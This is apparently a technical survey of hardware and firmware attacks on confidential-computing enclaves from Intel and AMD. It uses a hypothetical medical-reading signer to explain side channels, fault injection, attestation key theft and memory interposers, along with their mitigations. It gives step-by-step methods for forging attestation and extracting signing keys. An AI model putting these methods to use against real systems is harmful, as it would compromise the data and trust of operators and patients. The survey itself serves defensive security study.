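A cache is a small, fast memory inside the processor that holds recently used data in 64-byte lines. The host can push a line out of the cache, let the enclave run, and then use timing to find out whether the enclave brought it back. This shows which line the enclave used, but not its contents. If the enclave looks up a table entry whose position depends on the key, the host can learn about the key from that position.

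Rauscher and colleagues could aim such an attack at any memory location in a TDX machine. They recovered a full AES key from 8,986 encryptions by an implementation that uses lookup tables.

Hornetz and colleagues combined cache timing with the Intel commands that let the host block and unblock an enclave's memory pages. Without single-stepping, they traced memory accesses precisely enough to reconstruct users' prompts to a language model, with an average similarity of 91.5 per cent for Llama 3.2. Intel offers no way to disable these commands for a VM that does not need them, and a complete fix for the cache leaks requires new hardware. The attack worked because the tokenizer looks up each piece of text at an address that depends on the text. A signing routine that accesses the same addresses for every key and nonce does not reveal them through this kind of trace.

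### Performance counters

Processors count events such as completed instructions and branches (points where a program chooses between two paths), mainly to help engineers find slow code. Intel stops these counters while an enclave runs, but AMD left them on for SEV-SNP machines because cloud providers have legitimate uses for them.

In *CounterSEVeillance*, Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues (2025) found 228 kinds of event that an AMD host could observe from outside a confidential VM. They single-stepped a VM while it made an RSA signature with the Mbed TLS library and read three counters after each instruction: instructions completed, branches reached and branches taken. By matching the counts against the library's code, they could tell which way the program went at every branch that depended on the private key. One signature was enough to recover a 4,096-bit key. The attack succeeded with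 all ten test keys and took less than eight minutes for each.

AMD's fix on its Zen 5 server chips is to virtualise the counters so that the hypervisor no longer sees the guest's events. Asad and colleagues caution that AMD's attestation evidence does not directly show whether this protection is on. A hospital that depends on this protection therefore has to trust the company's settings.

Intel's approach of stopping the counters also had a gap. A physical processor core can run two programs at once, each on its own logical core. *Telescope* (2026) found eight counters on recent Intel chips that cover the whole physical core, so an attacker on one logical core could measure a confidential VM on the other. The attack recovered a 2,048-bit RSA key from Mbed TLS with an average error of less than one bit, which is easy to correct by trial. Medsign cannot keep an attacker off the neighbouring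 logical core, because the host decides what runs there.

### When equal ciphertext reveals equal data

The usual defence against all these attacks is constant-time code, which executes the same instructions and accesses the same addresses whatever the secret is. But the way AMD's processors encrypt memory created a leak that constant-time code does not stop.

AMD encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks. For a block of data P at address A, the memory controller computes:

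C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

E is encryption under the VM's key, T is a value that depends on the address A, and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. The same data gives different ciphertexts at different addresses, but the same ciphertext each time it is written to one address. SEV-SNP originally let the host read these ciphertexts.

AMD (2022) shows how this can expose an ECDSA nonce. To multiply a point by *k*, a common algorithm goes through the bits of *k* one at a time. If a bit is 1, it swaps two stored values, and if the bit is 0, it leaves them in place. A constant-time version writes to both locations in either case, so timing and memory accesses reveal nothing. The ciphertext still differs, as in this illustration with fictitious values:

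| Bit of *k* | Location A, before and after | Ciphertext the host sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, then 5 | c71e, then c71e |
| 1 | 5, then 9 | c71e, then 20ab |

A host that checks after every step can read the nonce bit by bit, then use the formula for *d* to compute the signing key from a single signature.

*CIPHERLEAKS* demonstrated this kind of attack on AMD machines in 2021. When a confidential VM stops running, the processor saves its registers, which hold the values it is working on, to a fixed place in memory. *CIPHERLEAKS* showed that an attacker could steal private keys from constant-time code by watching that place. According to *A Systematic Look at Ciphertext Side Channels on AMD SEV-SNP* (2022), the attack broke both RSA and ECDSA in OpenSSL. AMD fixed this by combining the registers with a fresh random value at each save. The 2022 paper pointed out that the rest of the VM's memory,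 which the fix did not cover, could leak in the same way.

These attacks had to wait for the enclave to write the same value again. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) shows how the host can test guesses instead. The host can send chosen data into the VM, for example as network traffic, and can ask AMD's security processor to move encrypted pages. Each move makes the hardware encrypt the page again for its new address. The attacker moves a page containing a guess to an address where the secret has been and compares the two ciphertexts, which match only if the guess is right.

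Guessing a random 16-byte block takes about 2¹²⁷ attempts on average, which is infeasible. But programs often copy data one byte at a time, and if the attacker already knows the rest of the block, the next byte has only 256 possible values. Schlüter and colleagues used this and similar methods in their Heracles attack to recover passwords, web session cookies and cryptographic keys from Mbed TLS. AMD has since published a feature that restricts page moves, but described it as a general update, not a response to Heracles.

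The more thorough fix is ciphertext hiding, which is also new with Zen 5 and unavailable on older AMD chips. The memory controller prevents the host from reading a VM's ciphertext, so the host has no ciphertexts to compare. Asad and colleagues explain that a VM can require this feature in its launch policy and that the attestation evidence records whether it is on. The hospital should add this setting to its checks.

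Intel's TDX returns a fixed pattern when the host tries to read an enclave's memory, which blocks software attacks that rely on such reads. However, TEE.fail tapped the memory bus and recovered ECDSA nonces from repeated ciphertext.

### Making the enclave miscalculate

The host can also cause errors in the enclave's calculations and learn from the results. RSA signatures are especially vulnerable. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. To save time, many programs calculate a signature separately for each prime and combine the two halves.

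Suppose the primes are 5 and 11, so N = 55, and anyone can check a signature by cubing it modulo 55. The correct signature on the message 2 is 18, because 18³ = 5,832, which is 2 modulo 55. If a fault corrupts only the half of the computation done modulo 11, the program might output 8 instead. The attacker cubes 8 to get 512, which is 17 modulo 55, and subtracts the message to get 15. The largest number that divides both 15 and 55 is 5, one of the secret primes.

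CacheWarp, an attack disclosed in 2023, caused faults on AMD machines by discarding data from the processor's cache before it reached memory, so the enclave continued with an old value. Researchers used it to recover a complete RSA key from an Intel cryptographic library and to log in to a server without a password. AMD released a microcode update for its third-generation EPYC chips, which were the first to support SEV-SNP.

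StackWarp followed in January 2026. idw's *StackWarp* (2026), announcing work at the German research centre CISPA, explains that an undocumented control bit let the host shift the stack pointer inside a running confidential VM from the other logical core. The stack pointer marks where a program keeps its temporary data and return addresses. The researchers rebuilt a 2,048-bit RSA key from faulty signatures. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD* (2026) describes the flaw as medium severity and lists the affected EPYC chips, from the 7003 to the 9005 series, which includes Zen 5. AMD has issued microcode updates.

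An enclave can protect against the RSA calculation above by checking each signature before releasing it. In the example, it would find that 8³ does not give 2 and discard the result. This check takes little compute and is worthwhile, but it would not stop StackWarp altogether. The researchers also ran their own code in the VM's kernel, where an attacker could copy any private key out of memory, whatever its algorithm.

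### Defences in the signing code

Each defence covers only some of the channels, so a developer has to combine several. *OBELIX* (Wichelmann, Rabich and colleagues, 2025) compares the main types, and the table gives its assessment of how well each protects secret data.

| Defence | Timing and caches | Single-stepping | Repeated ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-time code | Protects | Protects | Does not protect |
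| A fresh ciphertext for every write | Does not protect | Does not protect | Protects |

For Medsign, constant-time code should come first. It would have stopped the attacks on nonce generation in *TDXdown* and removed the branches that the performance counters exposed in Mbed TLS. Such code must be written carefully. When a program makes a nonce by shortening a longer random number, NIST's signature standard requires that number to have 64 extra bits, so that no nonce is noticeably more likely than another. wolfSSL followed this rule, but its nonces still leaked through the division used to shorten the number. A program can avoid that division by drawing a number of the right length and drawing again if it is too large.

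AMD suggests several ways to change the ciphertext with every write on chips that lack ciphertext hiding. A program can store a counter next to a secret value in the same 16-byte block, so the block changes with every write. It can combine the data with a new random mask before storing it. In the multiplication algorithm, it can write the result of each swap to a new location, where the ciphertext differs whether or not a swap took place. Developers have to apply these methods everywhere the secret is stored, including temporary copies.

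Masking also helps inside the calculation. Instead of inverting the nonce 12 directly, the signer can pick a random number such as 7, invert 12 × 7 = 84 to get 95, and multiply by 7 to get 665, which is 59 modulo 101, the same as before. The inversion routine never handles the nonce, and the mask changes every time. But the masking step needs the same care as the rest of the code. *Novel single-trace attacks on ECDSA and RSA* exploited a flaw in the countermeasure that Mbed TLS used to protect nonce inversion inside SGX.

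Changing the signature scheme gives limited protection. Schnorr signatures use s = k + d r mod n, so a known nonce again reveals *d*, and Moghimi and colleagues broke this scheme along with ECDSA. Ed25519, a popular relative, computes each nonce by hashing the message with a secret. This removes the need for a good random number generator at the time of signing, but the program must still keep the nonce hidden while using it. Signing the same message twice also reuses the nonce, which helps an attacker who can cause faults. If a fault changes *r* in one of the two runs, the attacker can solve for *d* from s − s′ = d(r − r′). RSA has no nonce, but Gast and colleagues needed only one RSA signature to recover the key.

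Limiting how often a key signs helps against attacks that combine small leaks from many signatures. At 2,000 readings a day, one server would take 85 days to produce the 170,000 signatures used against OpenSSL, unless the company submitted extra scans. If 500 servers shared the key, they would produce that many in about four hours. Medsign should therefore count signatures and generate a new key after a fixed number. A limit of 2,000 would still have been too high for the Intel module in *TPM-FAIL*, which leaked its key after 1,300. Medsign could set a much lower limit by signing only the root of a Merkle tree over each batch of 100 readings, which would need only 20 signatures a day.

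The signature limit works best if the key disappears when the enclave stops. If Medsign sealed the key, a rollback would reset the count. No limit protects against an attack that needs only one signature, such as reading a whole nonce from repeated ciphertext.

If Medsign drops the workload key and requests hardware evidence for every reading, AMD's security processor signs that evidence away from the cores the host controls. On Intel machines, the Quoting Enclave signs on cores the host controls, and the SGAxe attack extracted attestation keys from genuine SGX machines.

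## Software attacks on the platform's attestation

A thief who copies *sk* can forge Medsign's readings under only one public key, and the forgeries become worthless once recipients reject that key. The company gains far more by stealing the platform's attestation key, because it then needs neither Medsign nor a protected machine. It can generate a new key pair on a laptop and write evidence containing the audited program's measurement (5d08…a6b3), a debug flag of 0, and a hash of the new public key and the hospital's challenge. It signs this evidence with the stolen key. The hospital's first six checks pass, and the hospital accepts a signing key that has never been inside an enclave.

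Daily key rotation and separate keys for each server limit the damage from a stolen *sk*, but not from this attack, because the company can make evidence for as many new keys as it likes and for any other program that a verifier trusts.

The company can also obtain false evidence without stealing a key. When the platform produces evidence, it looks up the enclave's measurement and debug setting in its own records. If the host can alter those records, the platform signs a false statement with its genuine attestation key.

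| What the attacker controls | What they can forge | How a verifier can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| One workload key | Readings under one *pk* | Reject that *pk* |
| An attestation key | Evidence for any program and any *pk*, from any computer | Reject that attestation key |
| The records behind the evidence | Evidence for any program and any *pk*, but only from the vulnerable machine | Require a patched TCB version |

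### SGAxe and Intel's Quoting Enclave

Intel's Quoting Enclave runs on cores that the host controls, so any attack that reads enclave memory threatens the attestation key. Foreshadow, from 2018, was an early example. To save time, a processor starts on instructions before it knows whether the program is allowed to run them, and discards the results if not. The discarded work still leaves traces in the processor's caches and buffers, and an attacker can recover secrets from these traces.

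Intel responded to later attacks of this type with microcode that overwrote the leaky buffers. An attack called CacheOut got round this defence by pushing an enclave's data out of the cache, which could put the data into a buffer after the overwriting. In 2020, van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues, in *SGAxe*, used CacheOut against the Quoting Enclave:

1. They read the Quoting Enclave's sealing key from the processor. Intel's software erases this key from memory right after use, so they had only a short time to catch it.
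2. They used it to decrypt the file in which the Quoting Enclave stored its private attestation key.
3. They signed quotes for fake enclaves with that key, and the quotes passed Intel's attestation.

In Intel's newer design, the Quoting Enclave computes its attestation key from its sealing key, so an attacker who got the sealing key would not need the file.

The attack required administrator control of the operating system but no flaw in the enclave's code. CacheOut can read an enclave's memory while the enclave is idle, so constant-time code is no defence. The test machine had all of Intel's updates, although the researchers had to turn on a processor feature that operating systems had disabled.

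The scheme Intel used at the time made the theft more serious. It put millions of processors in one group, and in its anonymous mode a verifier could not tell which member had signed a quote. One stolen key could therefore cast doubt on the whole group. Intel did not recommend that mode by default, and in the other mode a verifier could recognise quotes from the same platform.

Van Schaik and colleagues reported their findings in October 2019, and Intel scheduled a microcode fix for 9 June 2020. Installing the fix also gives a machine a new sealing key.

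### Running code on AMD's secure processor

On AMD machines, the secure processor holds the attestation key. Shen and Qin reached the key through the firmware with two attacks, MilanLaunchy and BadFuse. They assumed an attacker who fully controls the host and can rewrite the flash chip that stores the motherboard's firmware. They rewrote the chip through the board's remote management controller, so they didn't need physical access to the machine.

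MilanLaunchy exploits the way Milan chips, the first with SEV-SNP, check encrypted firmware. AMD's signature covers the encrypted file, not the decrypted code. If an attacker changes the decryption key, the signature remains valid but the secure processor runs different code. Milan does authenticate the decryption key, but with a secret shared by all Milan chips, so extracting the secret from one chip defeats the check on all of them.

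Decrypting firmware with a wrong key produces effectively random bytes, so an attacker can try keys until the first four bytes form one useful instruction. This takes about 2³² attempts, or a few minutes of computing. Controlling two instructions would take about 2⁶⁴ attempts, which is infeasible, but one is enough because it can be a jump to code that the attacker has already placed in the secure processor's memory. The attacker can place code there because the boot ROM copies firmware into memory before checking its signature and leaves it there if the check fails.

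AMD had disclosed the decryption flaw in 2021 without technical details. Its fix was to stop distributing encrypted firmware for Milan and to raise the bootloader's version number. An attacker can still reinstall the old firmware, because Milan does not block downgrades and AMD cannot change the boot ROM. But the boot ROM gives old firmware only the old version's key material, so MilanLaunchy alone lets an attacker forge reports only for a version that a careful verifier already rejects.

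### Recovering the root seed

BadFuse removes that limit. The root seed is 256 bits stored in fuses, where an intact fuse is a 0 and a blown fuse is a 1. The boot ROM reads the seed when the machine starts and then blocks further reads until the next power cycle. Shen and Qin found that writes were not blocked, so firmware could still blow fuses in the region that holds the seed. They found two ways to exploit this.

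The first lets an attacker sign firmware in place of AMD. Milan has an undocumented feature that lets the fuses hold the hash of a custom public key, which the boot ROM then trusts instead of AMD's. An attacker who burns the hash of their own key into the fuses can sign firmware that has the highest version number, 255. In the notation used earlier, the boot ROM gives this firmware S₂₅₅ and T₂₅₄, which the firmware can use to compute the keys for every version.

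The second recovers the seed one bit at a time. The attacker blows one fuse, restarts the machine and checks whether its attestation key has changed. If the key is different, the fuse was intact and the bit was 0. If the key is the same, the fuse had already blown and the bit was 1. With a four-bit seed of 0110, the results would be:

| Fuse | Key after the restart | Original bit |
|---|---|---|
| First | Different | 0 |
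| Second | Same | 1 |
| Third | Same | 1 |
| Fourth | Different | 0 |

Attacking a real seed takes 256 restarts. If each took five minutes, the attack would last about 21 hours. The attack eventually blows every fuse in the seed, so the chip's own key no longer matches AMD's certificates. The attacker can still compute the original key on any computer. AMD had designed error correction and a checksum that could have exposed the altered fuses, but Shen and Qin found both switched off for the seed.

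### Why newer versions do not help

AMD's hash chain protects later versions only against an attacker who has stolen an intermediate value. An attacker who has the root seed, T₂₅₅, can hash it 248 times to get T₇ and, when AMD releases version 8, 247 times to get T₈. The same calculation continues through the firmware and microcode layers.

The resulting signatures verify against the certificates that AMD's key service issues, so raising the minimum TCB version does not protect a hospital against forged reports from that chip. The hospital can only decide whether to trust the chip, or the whole Milan generation, at all.

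Each chip has its own seed, so an attacker who steals one can forge reports only in that chip's name. But if a verifier accepts any genuine Milan chip, the company could buy one, extract its seed and use it to forge reports for any number of servers. Shen and Qin describe the VCEK as the secure channel for delivering the VLEK, the key that a cloud provider's machines share, so one stolen seed might expose that key too.

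Shen and Qin demonstrated the full attack on an EPYC 7413, a Milan processor. Zen 4 and Zen 5, the two later generations, compare the decrypted firmware with a signed hash, which stops MilanLaunchy. Threadripper PRO 59x5WX workstation chips share Milan's vulnerable boot ROM but have no VCEK, so the danger there is hidden firmware rather than forged attestation.

It is not yet known whether later chips also leave their seed fuses writable. This matters because BadFuse works with any method of running code on the secure processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one such method, which requires physical access, and lists fixes for Zen 4 as well as Milan.

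### AMD's response to the seed theft

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD in January 2026 and BadFuse in April. In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, AMD says that MilanLaunchy is a legacy attack that it mitigated in 2021 and that the attack is not possible on modern firmware. The brief does not mention the fuses or the root seed. AMD told the researchers that its internal expert saw no need to act on BadFuse, because it depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw that AMD had already disclosed.

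AMD's 2021 fix does not stop an attacker from reinstalling the vulnerable firmware. It relies on verifiers rejecting the old version, but BadFuse lets an attacker start from that version and forge reports for the newest one. The statement about modern firmware is true, but it does not rule out the attack because the attacker chooses which firmware the machine runs.

Shen and Qin recommend write protection for the seed fuses, mandatory error correction and removal of the custom-key feature. Most of these changes require new hardware or a new boot ROM, so they do little to protect Milan chips already in use. Asad and colleagues treat the seed theft as a failure of the trust anchor, because SEV-SNP assumes that the secure processor's firmware has no exploitable flaws. An attacker within the threat model can therefore defeat the system by finding a flaw in that firmware.

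### RMPocalypse

Other attacks corrupt the reverse map table instead of targeting AMD's keys. The table records who owns each page of memory, and the processor checks it to stop the hypervisor from writing to an enclave's pages. Each 4-kilobyte page needs a 16-byte entry, so a server with 4 terabytes of memory needs a 16-gigabyte table. This is too large to fit on the chip, so AMD keeps the table in ordinary memory, where its own entries protect it.

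These entries protect nothing until the secure processor writes them at start-up. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) found that the temporary protection during this period was incomplete. A barrier at the memory controller stopped the main cores from writing to the table in memory, but they could still hold altered data for it in their caches. When the secure processor finished and lifted the barrier, the host could write the cached data to memory, overwriting an entry.

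The host can take control of the whole table by changing a single entry, the one that protects the page where that entry is stored. Once the host marks that page as its own, it can change the other entries there, then those on neighbouring pages, and so on through the table.

The host can then write to the page where the secure processor keeps an enclave's measurement and debug setting. The secure processor encrypts this page but does not check whether anyone has altered it. It also uses the same encryption key for all enclaves until the next restart. A company could use these weaknesses to pass off a doctored Medsign as the audited one:

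1. It starts the audited Medsign and copies the encrypted measurement.
2. It starts a doctored version that can print its private key.
3. When the doctored version asks for evidence, the host replaces its encrypted measurement with the copy.
4. The secure processor decrypts the copy, gets 5d08…a6b3 and signs it along with the doctored program's public key.

The attestation key, chip and TCB version in this evidence are all genuine. Only the measurement is false.

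The company could also turn on debug mode in the audited Medsign after the hospital has checked it. Any change to the encrypted setting has about a 50 per cent chance of flipping the debug bit, although the host cannot choose what the setting will decrypt to. Ten attempts have a 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9 per cent, chance of success, and took Schlüter and Shinde at most 7.2 milliseconds. The host can then use the secure processor to decrypt any of the enclave's memory, including *sk*, and restore the original setting afterwards. The hospital's evidence showed a debug flag of 0, which was correct when the secure processor signed it.

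RMPocalypse requires control of the hypervisor but not physical access, and it worked on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. Schlüter and Shinde reported it in February 2025, and AMD released fixes that October, according to The Hacker News (2025). *CVE-2025-29939* (2026), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes another flaw that could let a privileged attacker write to the reverse map table during initialisation.

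### Fabricked and the chip's internal network

An attacker can also corrupt the table by stopping the secure processor's writes from reaching it. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) did this through Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. The motherboard's firmware sets some of the rules that route requests to memory or devices, and is then supposed to lock them. SEV-SNP treats this firmware as untrusted, but the secure processor did not check that it had locked the rules.

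Malicious firmware leaves the rules unlocked. Just before the secure processor sets up the table, the hypervisor changes the rules to send the processor's writes elsewhere. The secure processor reports success, but the table still contains whatever the hypervisor left there. The attacker can then forge a measurement or turn on debug mode, as in RMPocalypse. The forged attestation worked every time. Turning on debug mode took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds across 1,006 experiments.

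Fabricked requires control of both the hypervisor and the motherboard firmware, but not physical access. Many manufacturers block firmware that they have not signed. This block may stop an intruder, but AMD's attestation does not depend on it, and a company that owns its servers can choose a board without it. Intel also distrusts motherboard firmware and uses its own code to check the machine's configuration. Schlüter and colleagues could not test those checks because Intel does not document them.

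AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10. The rating counts a loss of integrity but no loss of confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that lets the host decrypt an enclave's memory. AMD describes the flaw as affecting some Zen 5 products, the only generation Schlüter and colleagues tested, but lists fixes for all three generations:

| Processors | Minimum SEV firmware version in the evidence | Release date of the fix |
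|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 (Zen 3) | 29, with a separate mitigation flag | 2 December 2025 |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 (Zen 4) | 28 | 15 December 2025 |
| EPYC 9005 (Zen 5) | 5 | 26 November 2025 |

Version requirements work here because the attacker has no key for the patched version. The hospital in the earlier example set its minimum SEV firmware version at 23, so it would have accepted an unpatched Zen 3 or Zen 4 machine. It now needs to require version 29 or 28, depending on the processor. It should also ask the company for a new signing key with fresh evidence, because a doctored Medsign could have leaked its key before the update.

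Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, attacked the same internal network on Zen 4 and Zen 5 while controlling only the hypervisor. They made the secure processor change settings that the hypervisor could not change itself, which turned off the protection that keeps devices out of enclaves' memory. They too could forge attestation and enable debug mode, in 1 to 25 milliseconds. They regard Fabricked and BREAKFAST as signs of a systemic weakness in how AMD protects the network from the hypervisor. AMD (2026) published a bulletin in May that recommends firmware updates, so the hospital will probably have to raise its minimum again.

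AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a related problem, in which a hypervisor setting makes the secure processor read out-of-date memory and lose an enclave's recent changes.

### BadAML and code outside the measurement

A host can also run its own code inside an enclave without altering the platform's records. The host supplies the virtual machine with ACPI tables, a standard set of descriptions of its hardware. The tables can include small programs in ACPI Machine Language (AML), which the virtual machine's kernel runs to manage devices. In BadAML, a 2025 attack by Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, a malicious host uses these programs to inject code into the kernel. Shen and Qin explain that this works because the launch measurement excludes the tables.

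BadAML requires control of the host but no physical access or stolen key. Code in the kernel can read *sk* or give Medsign false data to sign. The evidence still contains the correct measurement for the image that the host loaded, a debug flag of 0 and the machine's true TCB version. Raising the minimum TCB version would not help, because the secure processor measures what AMD designed it to measure.

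The virtual machine itself therefore has to guard against the tables. Shen and Qin recommend AMD's virtual machine privilege levels, which divide a confidential VM into more and less trusted parts. A virtual machine can also check the tables during boot, as Meta's WhatsApp service now does. If Medsign's developers add this check, the laboratory will have to approve the new image and revoke approval of the old one.

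## Attacks with physical access to the server

Vendors can counter most software attacks with new firmware, which verifiers can then require. Firmware has much less control over the wires around the processor, so someone who can open the server can disturb the chip's power supply, tamper with a memory module, or fit an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot to observe or alter memory traffic.

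These attacks are much cheaper than they long appeared. Chuang and colleagues built equipment to tap a memory bus, the wires that carry data between processor and memory, for under $1,000. They cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such equipment. Other teams have published similar devices, called interposers, with parts costing $159 and less than $50.

### Voltage glitching and BadRAM

In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Robert Buhren and colleagues attacked AMD's secure processor by lowering its supply voltage very briefly, which can make a processor get a single step wrong. They timed the drop to coincide with a check at start-up, and the secure processor then ran their own firmware, which read out the secrets used to derive the attestation keys. With these secrets they could compute a valid VCEK for any firmware version and forge reports without returning to the machine.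 The attack worked on all three generations of AMD chips that supported SEV at the time. BadFuse later achieved much the same result on one of those generations using only software.

Most later physical attacks target memory, which Shen and Qin say generally demands less of the attacker than inducing faults. Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address gives the same ciphertext. They also cannot detect whether the data they read back is outdated. Intel's original SGX, on personal computers, protected against such replayed data. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel dropped that protection to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

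The 2024 BadRAM attack required about $10 of equipment and one-time physical access to the memory module. Each module has a small chip that stores its capacity, which the processor reads at start-up. According to SecurityWeek, researchers from KU Leuven and the universities of Lübeck and Birmingham altered this chip so that the module reported a false capacity.

Suppose a 32-gigabyte memory module reports a capacity of 64 gigabytes. The processor uses addresses up to 64 gigabytes, but the module ignores the top address bit, so the addresses at 5 and 37 gigabytes refer to the same memory cell. If the page at 5 belongs to an enclave, AMD's reverse map table stops the host from writing there. But the table treats the page at 37 as a different page, so the host can write to the enclave's memory through it. The researchers used these duplicate addresses, called aliases, to defeat SEV-SNP's attestation.

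AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rates the flaw 5.3 out of 10. It also lists ways to carry out the attack without opening the server. For example, an administrator can do it from software if the memory module doesn't protect its capacity data. AMD responded with firmware that checks for aliases when the machine boots, as Intel's servers already did.

### WireTap

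WireTap and Battering RAM both appeared in autumn 2025 and work on DDR4, the older of the two types of memory now common in servers. WireTap's interposer is passive, so it observes memory traffic without altering it.

Intel (2025) describes how the researchers, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, built a dictionary that matched ciphertexts on the bus to their plaintexts. This works when the plaintext has few possible values. The researchers controlled when the enclave ran and watched it sign. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the equipment, mostly second-hand electronics, cost under $1,000 and that the attack extracted the machine's SGX attestation key.

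*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the extraction took less than 45 minutes and that Intel's verification library accepted the forged quotes. The researchers demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks. On the test version of Secret Network, they presented a forged quote, joined as a trusted machine and received the secret that all the network's enclaves share.

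### Battering RAM

Battering RAM defeats the boot-time check for aliases by creating an alias after the check has finished. Its interposer passes signals through unchanged while the machine starts, then changes some of the address signals on command. KU Leuven, whose researchers built the device with a colleague at Birmingham, says it cost less than 50 euros.

On SGX, the attack gave the researchers plaintext access to enclave memory. SGX on servers encrypts every enclave's memory under one key, so an attacker can take ciphertext from a victim's enclave and decrypt it inside their own. Intel accepts that an attacker could reach SGX attestation keys this way. On fully patched AMD machines, where each confidential VM has its own key, the researchers forged attestation instead. According to Keysight (2025), the alias lets an attacker replay old ciphertext. A company could use that to give a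 doctored version of Medsign the same measurement as the audited version, much as in RMPocalypse.

WireTap's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that the two attacks exploit complementary weaknesses of deterministic encryption, with WireTap mainly breaking confidentiality and Battering RAM mainly breaking integrity. Either attack is enough to undermine the attestation of a signing key, because a company that can read the enclave's memory can copy *sk*, and one that can alter the measurement can have its own program attested.

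### TEE.fail

DDR4 is being phased out, and neither attack extended to Intel's TDX. In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues published TEE.fail, which extended WireTap's method to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and so to TDX and AMD's Zen 5. They describe the attack as within reach of computer hobbyists with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and an outdated logic analyser, which records electrical signals. Intel's announcement on TEE.fail lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as the platforms concerned.

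The equipment can monitor only one memory channel, but an Intel server needs at least eight memory modules, with 16 channels, to run SGX or TDX. The attacker can work around this limit by using the operating system, which they control, to place the enclave's target data in physical memory on the monitored channel. They can also pause the enclave at the right moments.

#### How the attack recovers Intel's certification key

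The target was the Provisioning Certification Enclave, which holds the PCK, the one key on the machine that Intel certifies. To sign with ECDSA, this enclave multiplies a fixed point by a secret nonce. Many programs speed up this multiplication by preparing a table of multiples of the point, then looking up one entry for each group of a few bits in the nonce. With groups of four bits, a 256-bit nonce takes 64 lookups in a table of 16 entries.

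Constant-time code does not hide the entry's ciphertext on its way to and from memory. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the ciphertexts for the table entries and used it to match each ciphertext they saw during the multiplication to a table entry. In this example, each match gives four bits of the nonce, so 64 matches give all of it. They recovered the private key from a single signing operation.

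#### A forged quote that counts as up to date

The server under attack was fully updated, and Intel's verification data listed its status as "UpToDate". A company with the PCK from such a machine could generate an attestation key on a laptop, write a report stating that Intel's genuine Quoting Enclave holds the key, and sign the report with the PCK. It could then use this key to forge a quote for the audited Medsign, just as it could with a stolen attestation key.

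All the hospital's checks on the evidence pass, even though no enclave exists. Every certificate in the chain to Intel's root is genuine. The PCK's certificate lists current firmware versions because the key came from a machine that had them. The key is on no revocation list because nobody outside the company knows about the theft.

A microcode update normally changes a machine's PCK, so Intel could in effect cancel the stolen one by raising the minimum TCB version. The company that stole the key could then install the update and extract the new key the same way. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine in current processors.

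#### The effect on GPU evidence

Chuang and colleagues did not compromise Nvidia's attestation key, but they used forged TDX evidence to pass off another computer's GPU attestation as their own. Besides the chat interface built on dstack, they ran a Jupyter notebook hosting tool without any TEE protection.

Binding the GPU report more tightly to the TDX quote does not help if the attacker can sign the quote. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system for running workloads on strangers' computers. The system puts Nvidia's signed report inside the TDX quote, and a key broker releases the VM's disk encryption key only if the quote passes Intel's attestation service and the measurements match. A computer's owner with a stolen PCK could forge a quote containing any genuine GPU report and the measurements the broker expects, and receive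 the disk key.

#### Attacks on the workload's own keys

Chuang and colleagues also broke BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for Ethereum. A dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of other people's transactions without detection.

The attack on Secret Network read the private key of one machine's Secret enclave directly from the bus, which gave the attackers the network's master key. Unlike WireTap, it did not target Intel's certification and quoting enclaves. A program like Medsign could therefore still be exposed even if Intel made its own enclaves perfectly secure against this attack.

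The AMD result is of this kind too. Ciphertext hiding on Zen 5 limits what software can read through the memory controller, but an interposer sits between the controller and the memory, where it can still capture the ciphertext. Chuang and colleagues extracted ECDSA signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time code inside a confidential VM on Zen 5. These are workload keys, equivalent to *sk*, and not the VCEK, so a thief cannot use them to forge AMD evidence.

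### DDRop

TEE.fail only observes memory traffic, and DDR5's redesigned command bus makes the memory aliases used in Battering RAM impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presents another way to interfere with DDR5, using an interposer that drops selected writes. The interposer causes the memory module to discard a write command as faulty and blocks the module's error signal, so the processor continues as if the write had succeeded.

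When a write is dropped, the old ciphertext stays in place. It is still valid for that address and key, so it decrypts without error when the processor next reads it. This could roll back Medsign's record of used random values while the record is still in memory. Encryption does not prevent the attack, because the attacker never needs to read anything, and the attack does not require a bug in the enclave's program.

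The parts for one interposer and its controller cost $159 when bought for a batch of ten, not counting development and assembly. TEE.fail's equipment was bulky and had to slow the memory bus down, which made it easier to notice. DDRop runs at full DDR5 speed and takes minutes to install. After installation, the attacker works entirely in software, with control of the hypervisor and BIOS.

#### A genuine report with a false measurement

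The forgery on TDX starts with a confidential VM's page tables, which the TDX module manages and encrypts with the VM's key. When the module adds a page to these tables, it first fills the page with empty entries.

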